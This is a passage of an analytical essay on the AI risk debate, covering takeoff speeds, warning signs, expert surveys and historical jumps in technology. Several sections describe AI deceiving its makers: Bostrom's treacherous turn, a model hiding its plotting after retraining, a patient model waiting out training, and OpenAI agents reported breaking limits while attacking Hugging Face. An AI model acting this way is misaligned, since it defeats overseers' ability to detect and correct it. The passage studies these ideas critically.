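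By 2021, Yudkowsky thought reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He recalled Hanson expecting AI to need separate training for many specific domains, yet GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, generalised across them with a simpler architecture than Yudkowsky had expected. His claim about generality seems fair. But GPT-3 learned its abilities from a vast stock of human writing rather than by rewriting itself, and within about two years several other companies had comparable models, which is closer to Hanson's picture of shared progress.

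### Steady progress on an unfamiliar scale

People could also be surprised without an intelligence explosion. We tend to compare clever people with less clever people, and Yudkowsky thought this gave us a badly distorted scale. He wrote that the range from "village idiot to Einstein" is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. An AI improving at a constant rate could spend years below the human range and then cross it in a few months.

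*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, gives the example of an AI that goes from 66 to 200 on some measure in a year and changes everything in society. People later work out that this was the right measure, and that progress on it had been equally fast in earlier years. This progress is continuous, but it would still be bad for Goertzel's plan, because his artificial toddlers might not stay at that stage long enough to teach anyone much.

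Yudkowsky and Soares describe another way ordinary improvements could produce a sudden change. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that human intelligence may have needed many separate abilities to be good enough at once. Today's AIs may be missing something that early humans had, such as good long-term memory. If so, fixing that one weakness might greatly increase what the whole system can do. They add that even if the comparison with human evolution fails, AI progress will probably be choppy for other reasons.

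Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the classic arguments relied too much on picturing AI as an isolated "brain in a box". In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he described how AI might take over one task after another while individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of those things, and it may exist alongside many other very capable systems. On this account, there is no single day on which AI goes from harmless to able to take over the world.

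### Would anyone sound the alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued against relying on people to notice and respond if AI gradually gets more dangerous. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it.

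Yudkowsky's explanation was that people look at others to see whether reacting would be embarrassing. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but an alarm makes it socially acceptable to walk out. He thought there would be no such alarm for AGI, because respectable people could still say it was decades away whatever AI managed to do.

Yudkowsky also argued that the people closest to a technology can misjudge when it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi thought there was a 90 per cent chance that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky concluded that AGI might look much the same to its builders whether it was two years away or fifty, not that it was near. At a conference, he had asked a panel to name the least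 impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, two people offered answers, much more tentatively than they had predicted that AGI was decades away.

The historical examples are weaker than they look, because they are all cases in which a technology came sooner than an expert expected, and there are plenty in which experts expected one too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The reactor's history also counts against Yudkowsky's claim about alarms. The physicist Leo Szilard took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously while Fermi doubted it, and Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt is dated August 1939, more than three years before the Chicago pile worked. People acted on an argument and some early experiments,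 without waiting for a clear alarm.

In 2021, the AI forecaster Katja Grace argued that fire alarms were the wrong model for public discussion of AGI, since people respond to many dangers as evidence slowly accumulates. Garfinkel similarly told Lempel and colleagues that if progress is gradual, people will probably see minor versions of a safety problem before an extreme one. He granted that this would not be enough by itself, citing climate change as a danger that people saw coming and still did not handle well.

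Yudkowsky had accepted much of this reasoning in 2013. He told the meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on "neat charts", but he did not expect one. Later he also doubted that a disaster would do much good. He noted that Covid-19 had killed about six hundred thousand Americans by September 2021 and that their institutions had hardly changed.

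Slow deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as a protection, could even remove some of the warnings. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay the car's approval. If products reach the public slowly, voters and politicians may see little change while unreleased systems get much stronger.

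### An AI that makes people smile

Yudkowsky thought that even if the makers had plenty of time for tests, the results might tell them little about a superintelligence. In the MIRI transcript of the 2013 meeting, he accepted statistical reasoning where its assumptions hold. If you draw a thousand good items from a barrel and every draw is independent, you can be pretty confident that the next one will be good, since a standard estimate puts the chance of a bad item at 1 in 1,002. But testing an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then releasing it into the world is like drawing from one barrel to predict what will come out of a different one.

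His example of such a context change was an AI that pursues smiling faces rather than happiness, and passes every test until it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly. He had used a similar example in his 2008 chapter to argue against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and value it.

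Steinhardt called a system with the goal of making people smile "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI" and expected it to break down long before it became superintelligent. Amodei said that it had "a very brittle model of the world". He argued that to make people smile, it would need to know in detail what causes smiles, which ordinarily means knowing what makes people happy. It seemed strange to him that its makers would give such a sophisticated system such a crude goal.

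Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. They knew its behaviour had been good 10,000 times, but they never knew what its goal was. Nothing has gone wrong from the AI's point of view, because it achieves its goal both before and after it becomes powerful.

This answers the charge of brittleness, since a system can know what people value without pursuing it. Steinhardt agreed later in the conversation. He thought an AI would form concepts of everything people care about, if only to predict what they do, but that nothing would necessarily connect those concepts to its actions. Yudkowsky added that the concept an AI needs for predicting human approval includes every way of fooling people into approving. When Karnofsky asked whether there was no natural difference between that concept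 and human flourishing, Yudkowsky answered that an AI would have no practical reason to work out the difference unless it already cared.

Amodei's puzzle about the crude goal is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky showed that an AI with such a goal is possible, but not that training would tend to produce it. Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning already gives systems subtle behaviour that nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces, and asked why human preferences should be different. Testers can also include cases where someone smiles without being happy, such as a polite smile from someone in pain, so that an AI that pursues smiles fails in the laboratory.

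Yudkowsky argued that even better tests would miss some conditions, because those conditions cannot occur until the AI is superintelligent. He also saw a problem with self-modification. If each change an AI makes to itself has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals, the goals have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand changes. He therefore wanted something close to a proof that self-modification would preserve the AI's goals.

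The dangerous stage can surprise an AI's makers even without a sudden jump in ability. The AI only has to gain, at some point, an option it never had during testing. Gradual progress does make the danger easier to find. An AI whose only goal is to produce smiles might start with flattery, which its makers could notice well before it can do anything drastic. But they would still have to recognise the flattery as a symptom of the wrong goal rather than a bad habit to train away.

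### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an AI that, unlike the one in the smile example, hides its goals. Its makers would not want those goals, and it understands that they will switch it off or retrain it if they find out. It therefore has a reason to behave well for as long as they can stop it. Once it is strong enough that they can't, it no longer has that reason and acts on its real goals. Bostrom called this change the "treacherous turn".

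Bostrom argues that an AI with good goals and a patient AI with bad ones would behave alike in the laboratory. Years of increasingly good behaviour could persuade an entire industry that smarter AI is safer, and the rule would hold until it suddenly failed. In principle, the AI need not even plan to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagined one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It does this by being useful while it is weak, then by putting electrodes into the sponsor's brain once it is strong enough.

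How much good behaviour should reassure the makers depends on how many bad AIs their tests would catch. Suppose they begin by thinking there is an even chance that their AI has bad goals, and it passes every test. If every bad AI would pass, they have learned nothing and the chance is still 50 per cent. If the tests catch 60 of every 100 bad AIs and never fail a good one, the chance drops to about 29 per cent. Good behaviour is therefore no evidence at all only if the deception is practically perfect. But even if it isn't, makers who ignore the possibility of deception will be far too confident.

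Deception also takes skill, and an AI may have bad goals before it has that skill. Goertzel made this objection in his 2015 review of Bostrom's book. He expected a "sordid stumble", in which an AI without desirable values would reveal that it lacked them well before it could deceive anyone about it. Yudkowsky has conceded part of this. In a written discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn in September 2021, he gave better than even odds that an AI would first work out that it could gain by taking over, and only later realise that it should hide this from its operators.

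He expected the operators to waste the opportunity. They would see the AI plotting, train it until it stopped, and think they had fixed the problem, when the AI might only have learned to hide its plotting. An AI at this stage would have little reason to hurry, because even with a 90 per cent chance of success, it could do better by waiting for 99 per cent.

Slow progress helps if an early AI is clumsy enough for its makers to catch it plotting, and if they then find out why. Otherwise, slow progress gives a deceptive AI more time to build a record of good behaviour.

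### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares brought many of these arguments together for general readers in their 2025 book. Since developers grow AIs rather than craft them, they argue, training selects for behaviour and leaves the goals behind that behaviour largely to chance. They compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for energy-rich food. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste without supplying the energy. (In 2013, Yudkowsky had used high-fructose corn syrup to make a similar point. Steinhardt replied that people in the modern world "don't go that haywire".)

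The book's other main argument is that an AI's makers can correct their mistakes only until it is powerful enough to kill everyone. They have to develop their methods on weaker AIs, but the methods must work on the first critical attempt, when they are first used on an AI that powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground as much as they like, but nobody can go up and repair it if it fails in space.

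Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, thought this argument still depended on the fast intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky used to defend, and that the book did too little to show one would happen. If AIs improve gradually, researchers can study each generation before they build the next, and the gap they have to cross is much smaller. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, published a reply arguing that the book's thesis did not require a fast takeoff, though he thought one was likely.

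Harms seems to be right that gradual progress can still cross a threshold at a particular moment, just as a river rising by a centimetre an hour can. But Collier's objection matters a lot for estimating how likely disaster is. If the first AI past the threshold is barely stronger than the one before it, most of what researchers learned from the earlier one may still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares need a further reason to think it will not, such as an AI that has been waiting for its chance, or an option that appears only when the AI can overpower people.

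The philosopher William MacAskill also thought the book relied too heavily on a sudden change, and he criticised its comparison between AI training and evolution. Humans evolved without any test of how they would behave in a world with supermarkets, whereas developers can put an AI into many unusual situations, including ones designed to bring out bad behaviour, and retrain it if they don't like the results. They can also partly examine its internal workings. MacAskill is right that this makes developers better placed than evolution was, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that retraining an AI until it passes such tests can also teach it to hide its goals.

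## A third view, and who holds which view today

The builders expected to learn from each system before they made the next, while the theorists expected one of those systems to surprise its makers. Both could be right, because a company can spend years deliberately building AI, test every version, and still find abilities or goals in the latest one that nobody planned. Some of the people closest to the technology now describe their work roughly this way.

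### Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy

Steinhardt, who told Yudkowsky in 2013 that a badly designed AI mostly "just wouldn't function", published the essay series *More Is Different for AI* in 2022. He divided thinking about the risks of machine learning (ML) into an Engineering approach and a Philosophy approach. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems and work on problems that are already serious, or minor but likely to grow. People who take the Philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and will consider thought experiments that would be absurd for current systems, such as Bostrom's AI that cares only about making paperclips.

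Engineers and Philosophers both predict that AI systems with the wrong objectives will become a bigger problem. Engineers believe this because of products like Facebook's recommender system, and Philosophers because of arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Philosophers are more confident and think the problem could threaten humanity's existence. Both groups also worry about how systems will behave in conditions missing from their training, but they have different conditions in mind. Philosophers expect more data to fix most of self-driving cars' mistakes, and they worry more about situations for which people could not provide data even in principle.

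Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, though he had more sympathy for Philosophy than the median ML researcher, whose sympathy he put at about zero per cent. He moved towards Philosophy because of what he saw happen in ML itself.

### Why more can be different

The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can produce something new in kind. Steinhardt calls such changes emergence, and Fermi's pile is one of his examples. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* gives four main examples from ML. Cheaper storage made it practical for machines to learn from large amounts of data, and faster computers later made it practical to train deep neural networks. Then OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned out to handle new tasks from instructions or a few examples, although nobody had explicitly trained them to. On one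 translation test, GPT-3 models' scores rose from 5 to 25 as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The last example is "grokking", which Power and colleagues identified in 2021. They trained networks on logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, a network could answer every problem it had trained on but almost none of the new ones. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that it had only memorised the answers. After around 100,000 steps, its score on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

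These examples are a problem for anyone who predicts the future of AI by extending current trends. Steinhardt dated the four changes to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so the increasing frequency of such breaks is itself a trend.

The argument rests on very little evidence. Steinhardt admitted in *More Is Different In Other Domains* that extrapolating from four data points is "pretty sketchy", and that he might have picked examples that told a good story. He relied instead on other sciences, especially biology, where emergence is very common. His four examples also differ quite a bit. Anyone could have watched the price of a gigabyte of storage fall from over $100,000 in 1981 to around $9,000 in 1990, but there is much less warning when a network suddenly solves problems after 99,000 steps of apparent failure.

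One reader complained that all this evidence came from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that he did not think either was superior. He thought most ML researchers relied 95 per cent on empiricism and 5 per cent on philosophy, and he recommended a split closer to half and half. He put himself at 70–30 "since I love data". The reader had a point, though, because Philosophy can give people reason to expect surprises without identifying which ones.

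### Using a thought experiment without believing it

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigned weights to the comparisons he uses to predict what future AI will be like. He gave current ML 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans only 0.3. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, one of his worries about comparing AI with people is that it encourages anthropomorphism. The nine weights total 10.7, so current ML accounts for a bit over a third and thought experiments for just under a fifth.

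*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* shows how he uses a thought experiment, in this case about deceptive alignment, which is Bostrom's treacherous turn in a system that is still being trained. Training changes a model when its actions score badly on a measure its designers chose, so if a model acts on a different goal of its own, training will make it pursue that goal less.

Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive to wait could be. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, a million rounds follow it, and the model gets one point, by its own standards, for each round in which it pursues its own goal. An impatient model might collect 50 points before training changes it. A patient model gets no points during training, because it does what its designers reward, and then collects a million points afterwards.

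Steinhardt first thought the story was crazy, because it "just wasn't how ML systems worked". Then he noticed that his intuition depended on ML being bad at long-term planning and at understanding the training process. Both abilities are useful for many tasks, so they could emerge without anyone designing them.

That removed only some of his doubts. A model that shares its designers' aims also gets a perfect score in training, so the score gives no reason to expect a deceptive model instead. Researchers don't understand the tendencies that determine which kind of model training produces. A model might also learn what its designers want long before it can plan a deception, since a goal is usually simpler to learn than a whole way of behaving. And detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. Steinhardt ended up expecting something like deceptive alignment, but probably different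 in many details.

This gave him experiments to run. He became more interested in supervising how a model reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves. He wanted to study whether models develop "drives", comparable to human curiosity or the desire for approval, that lead them to make long-term plans, and to look harder for cases where larger models behave worse in unfamiliar conditions. The evidence he had seen suggested that larger models behave better in such conditions, but the thought experiment gave him reason to suspect that the trend might reverse.

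He disagrees with Philosophy most about how much people can learn from current systems. Researchers discovered in 2013 that small changes to an input can fool a neural network. As far as Steinhardt knew, this was still true of every network in 2022, despite important changes in how people trained them.

Steinhardt also uses the example of Fermi's reactor, which Yudkowsky had used to argue for working out the theory first. Steinhardt points out that besides having a theory, Fermi measured the pile carefully as it grew and had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. Steinhardt thought AI researchers lacked both the understanding and the instruments, and would need thought experiments and real experiments to get them.

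### "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described AI in much the same way in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, he calls it "grown more than designed" (Pachocki, 2026).

He makes clear that the programme is deliberate. Around 2017, OpenAI's researchers saw that several of their projects kept improving with more computing power. They sought far more of it than they had planned to use, and concentrated on a few methods that could use it. In mid-2023, early results convinced Pachocki that they could do the same with reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in the idea that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

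But like Amodei, Pachocki thinks nobody fully understands what this programme produces. He compares the study of AI to neuroscience, where researchers can find small mechanisms but cannot fully describe what the whole system does. He writes that the company's large training runs are experiments whose results are sometimes surprising and get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

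He doesn't say which results were surprising or by how much, so his remark is weak evidence for a discontinuity. He expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones. But he also writes that, over several years, AI keeps getting more intelligent as people run it on larger computers, so those jumps may fit that trend. His essay is much better evidence that makers find abilities and tendencies in AI that they did not design.

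Builders can take some comfort from it. As they expected, AI came from organised effort and a long series of systems, and Pachocki says that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress on AI in general. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which was essential for making early AI assistants. He also says that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, though that is a company's assessment of its own product. People are also still in charge of the programme. Fortune (2026) quotes a companion post in which OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". More than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents between four and eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once.

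Pachocki concedes more to the theorists. He writes that nobody can assume an AI holds human principles by default. He considers context change the central difficulty of alignment, because smarter systems work in conditions increasingly unlike those they were trained in. For instance, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits, violating the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He also has a "strong expectation" that current progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

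Pachocki doesn't accept the theorists' remedy of working out the theory first. He thinks researchers are unlikely to soon have a satisfactory theory of how AI generalises, at least without help from more powerful AI. Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2013, and Yudkowsky replied that the help might come too late. Pachocki seems to share some of that worry, because he also wants AI companies to slow down while his company's main method of monitoring its models becomes less reliable.

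OpenAI has reasons to make its technology sound both powerful and safe, but readers don't have to rely on Pachocki alone for the claim that AI is grown. Amodei, who runs a competing company, also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this.

### A survey of 111 experts

Leading figures may not be typical of the field. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work.

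Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from ML and four from AI safety, and when they thought humanity should build AGI. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a stricter definition than most. Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then read a short passage and rated them again. To write the statements, Field had the language model Claude extract the main objections from 42 interviews with AI experts. The table gives the first ratings for seven of the nine statements.

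| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing ML methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
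| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two views of AI. Some see it as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want more caution.

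The data don't quite show two groups of people. Field looked for pairs of statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and drew a link wherever the correlation was at least 0.25. Such correlations can appear without separate groups, as they do between height and weight. The percentages suggest plenty of overlap, since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

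Many respondents did not know the theorists' vocabulary. Only 21 per cent were at least fairly familiar with "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's point that some intermediate aims serve many different goals. (Field's abstract mistakenly describes this as the share who had "heard of" the term.) Only 8 per cent were as familiar with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for a Friendly AI. But 43 per cent had little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of ML, so some of this unfamiliarity may only reflect how specialised AI research has become.

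The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety terms, and Field suspects that scepticism often comes from not knowing the arguments. The relationship is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried. When Field gave people something to read about AI, including an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, their opinions barely changed. The reading took only a few minutes, but it should have changed opinions a little more if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

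Only about one in ten people replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to. Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since all nine averages that Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh. With so few, it is risky to conclude much from the most surprising result in the table, that safety researchers are more confident than academics or industry staff that existing methods can produce AGI. If that result held up in a larger sample, part of the disagreement about danger would be about whether today's systems are early versions of AGI.

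Field cites a far larger survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024 by the research group AI Impacts. Roughly 40 per cent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent. He warns that views in this field change quickly, so results even a few years old may no longer hold.

### Where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree

Yann LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found little sign that the two men value different things or that one of them has his facts wrong. The study first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

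The study used interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and a third model combined the results. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, a total of 9,182 pairs. Where two arguments conflicted, the models looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

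On average, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 per cent. Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project in which opposing experts worked together for months. The experts reached little agreement, but that project also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

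LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. The models traced their dispute to three roots:

1. Will AI's capabilities grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
2. Could many good AIs, working in different hands, make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
3. People have found countermeasures to earlier technologies. Does that history apply to a risk that allows no second chance?

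LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to persuade them, and he expects the assistants to work like spam filters. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.

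LeCun says the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety. These conclusions don't directly contradict each other, since an aircraft manufacturer would accept both about flying. Yampolskiy rejects the comparison because an airline can learn from a crash, but nobody could learn from human extinction. So even if LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, he still has to show that people will survive every serious failure along the way.

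Koçak and colleagues sum up the wider debate on existential risk as "design versus emergence". Pessimists most often argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Six of the optimists' arguments depend on AI being designed rather than evolved, and therefore lacking the drives that would make it dangerous. Pachocki's essay weakens those six arguments, because if AI grows during training, its makers cannot rule out a drive just by saying they never put it in. That doesn't mean such drives will appear, since many things that grow are harmless.

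The study covers one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and people may give different reasons in public than they have in private. The method also relies on language models to judge arguments about language models. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly, which is easier than deciding where two arguments conflict.

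### Explaining the other side's beliefs

People in this dispute often explain their opponents' views by their circumstances. In January 2014, Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that he kept meeting AI scientists who thought AGI was feasible within fifty years and would be transformative, but who wrote as if making it safe would be fairly straightforward. He wondered whether they believed this or were writing it for funding and status. In MIRI (2014), a paraphrased record of the conversation, Steinhardt says he isn't sure, but suggests that they might be underestimating the difficulty, as people often do with their own plans. They might also not be used to thinking about how things go wrong, or might not want to believe their work could do harm.

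Training probably explains some of the difference. ML researchers learn to trust measurements, and Muehlhauser found that many had barely thought about the long-term future of AI. One might tell him that AI was 300 years away without having read anything on the subject. Steinhardt defended them, saying that even the best people have been terrible at long-range prediction, so researchers do better to identify the next challenge and work on that. This is a sensible rule for choosing a research project, but it doesn't support a confident belief that AI is 300 years away.

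Builders also work every day with systems that fail, so they know a great deal about what AI gets wrong. Theorists can easily miss this, and the safety researchers in Field's sample were slightly less familiar with ML concepts than the others. But seeing so many failures can make it hard to imagine a system without them. Steinhardt, for example, at first rejected deceptive alignment because of weaknesses that a later system might not have.

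Field's survey offers some evidence, though far from conclusive, that commercial interest in selling AI is not the main cause of scepticism about its risks. If it were, people in industry should be much less worried than academics. They rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" only 0.3 points higher than academics did, while the gap between academics and safety researchers was 1.7. People in industry were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. However, the survey had few industry respondents, and academics may have their own reasons to defend the field. Charities that raise money to prevent a catastrophe also have a financial interest, because they would have trouble raising it if donors stopped expecting one.

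Selection effects seem to deserve more attention than they get. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and people who think that is silly are more likely to spend their careers on something else. Safety researchers are therefore worried partly because of who joins the field, and AI builders are calm partly because of who stays in theirs. How many people in either group are worried is weak evidence about the risk, but selection doesn't make either group's arguments wrong.

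### Steinhardt and Amodei

These two suggest that people's jobs and training don't determine their views. In his 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, Steinhardt sounded like a builder. He disagreed with the orthogonality thesis, one of the first things he had noticed on MIRI's website. He didn't think decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, was likely to matter for AI safety. He wanted to start with today's systems and work up to more complex ones, although he warned that the harder problems might need entirely different work. But he already thought AI safety was really important, and said it was hard to justify being very confident of either a good or a bad outcome. Eight years later, he was telling ML researchers to take thought experiments about deceptive AI seriously, though he still gave data more weight than philosophy in his own predictions.

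Amodei also argued against Yudkowsky in 2013. By 2025 he had come to agree with Yudkowsky about how opaque AI would be, though he continued to build it.

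## Is AI progress gradual and predictable?

LeCun expects AI to improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy doesn't. They disagree about the future, but by late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about past progress. That evidence is easy to misread because smooth progress can also be fast, and people can still fail to predict it.

### Smooth progress can be fast

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). But people can apply these categories only if they agree on when a takeoff starts and ends. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year.

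Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected a "slow" takeoff, in which world output would double in four years. Doubling currently takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff, with growth of about 19 per cent a year, would be unlike anything in economic history. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and that would already transform the world.

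Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares continuous AI progress to Mount Everest. No point on the mountain is much higher than the points a millimetre away, but the mountain is still steep. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

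AI's output can grow smoothly and still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, in which the economy doubles within one year before it has completed a doubling over four years. Suppose that AI can fully replace human workers, that people produce 100 units a year, and that AI's output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from 100 units to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years before the start of that doubling, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was 101, so a little growth in human output is enough to complete the four-year doubling first, and the takeoff is slow. If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling comes when it rises from 12.5 units to 125. The economy has grown by only about 12.5 per cent in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast.

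The tripling example comes from a comment, apparently by Christiano, on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. He wrote that he had originally given fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance and would now say 40 to 50 per cent.

Nobody can apply the test yet, because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. The test may also give a late warning, since slow adoption of AI would delay its effect on economic statistics.

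### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts measures a sudden jump in a technology by extending the earlier trend and working out how many years of progress at the old rate the jump equals. For example, the tallest structures rose from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years. Then the Egyptians built the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres. At the old rate, the extra height would have taken about another 43,000 years.

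*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 38 trends, ten events each clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of progress. These included the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a superconductor from 1987. Another five events produced jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 jumps of at least ten years occurred in trends too noisy or too short for Grace to consider them clearly remarkable.

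About a third of the trends had at least one of the large jumps. But AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps, and offered a bounty for suggestions, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large jump in any given year, and large jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of its total progress. The yearly chance is the less worrying figure for AI, but the 14 per cent seems more relevant if AI is about to make as much progress in ten years as other technologies made in centuries.

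Some of the jumps came from gradual improvements that had not mattered before. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping.

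In 1957, the first intercontinental missile cut the time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks that anyone watching the trends in rockets could plausibly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that AI could also advance suddenly, because fixing one weakness could make many existing abilities useful. The history of flight suggests that they could be right and that people could still predict the change, but only if they measured the right thing.

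The size of a jump also depends on which curve you use to extend the earlier trend. The SS *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If you extend the earlier sizes of British warships along a straight line or an exponential curve, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the warships' sizes were closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Yudkowsky's equation for self-improving AI gives a curve of the same shape when *a* is 2. Ship sizes did not keep following the hyperbola, and on many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

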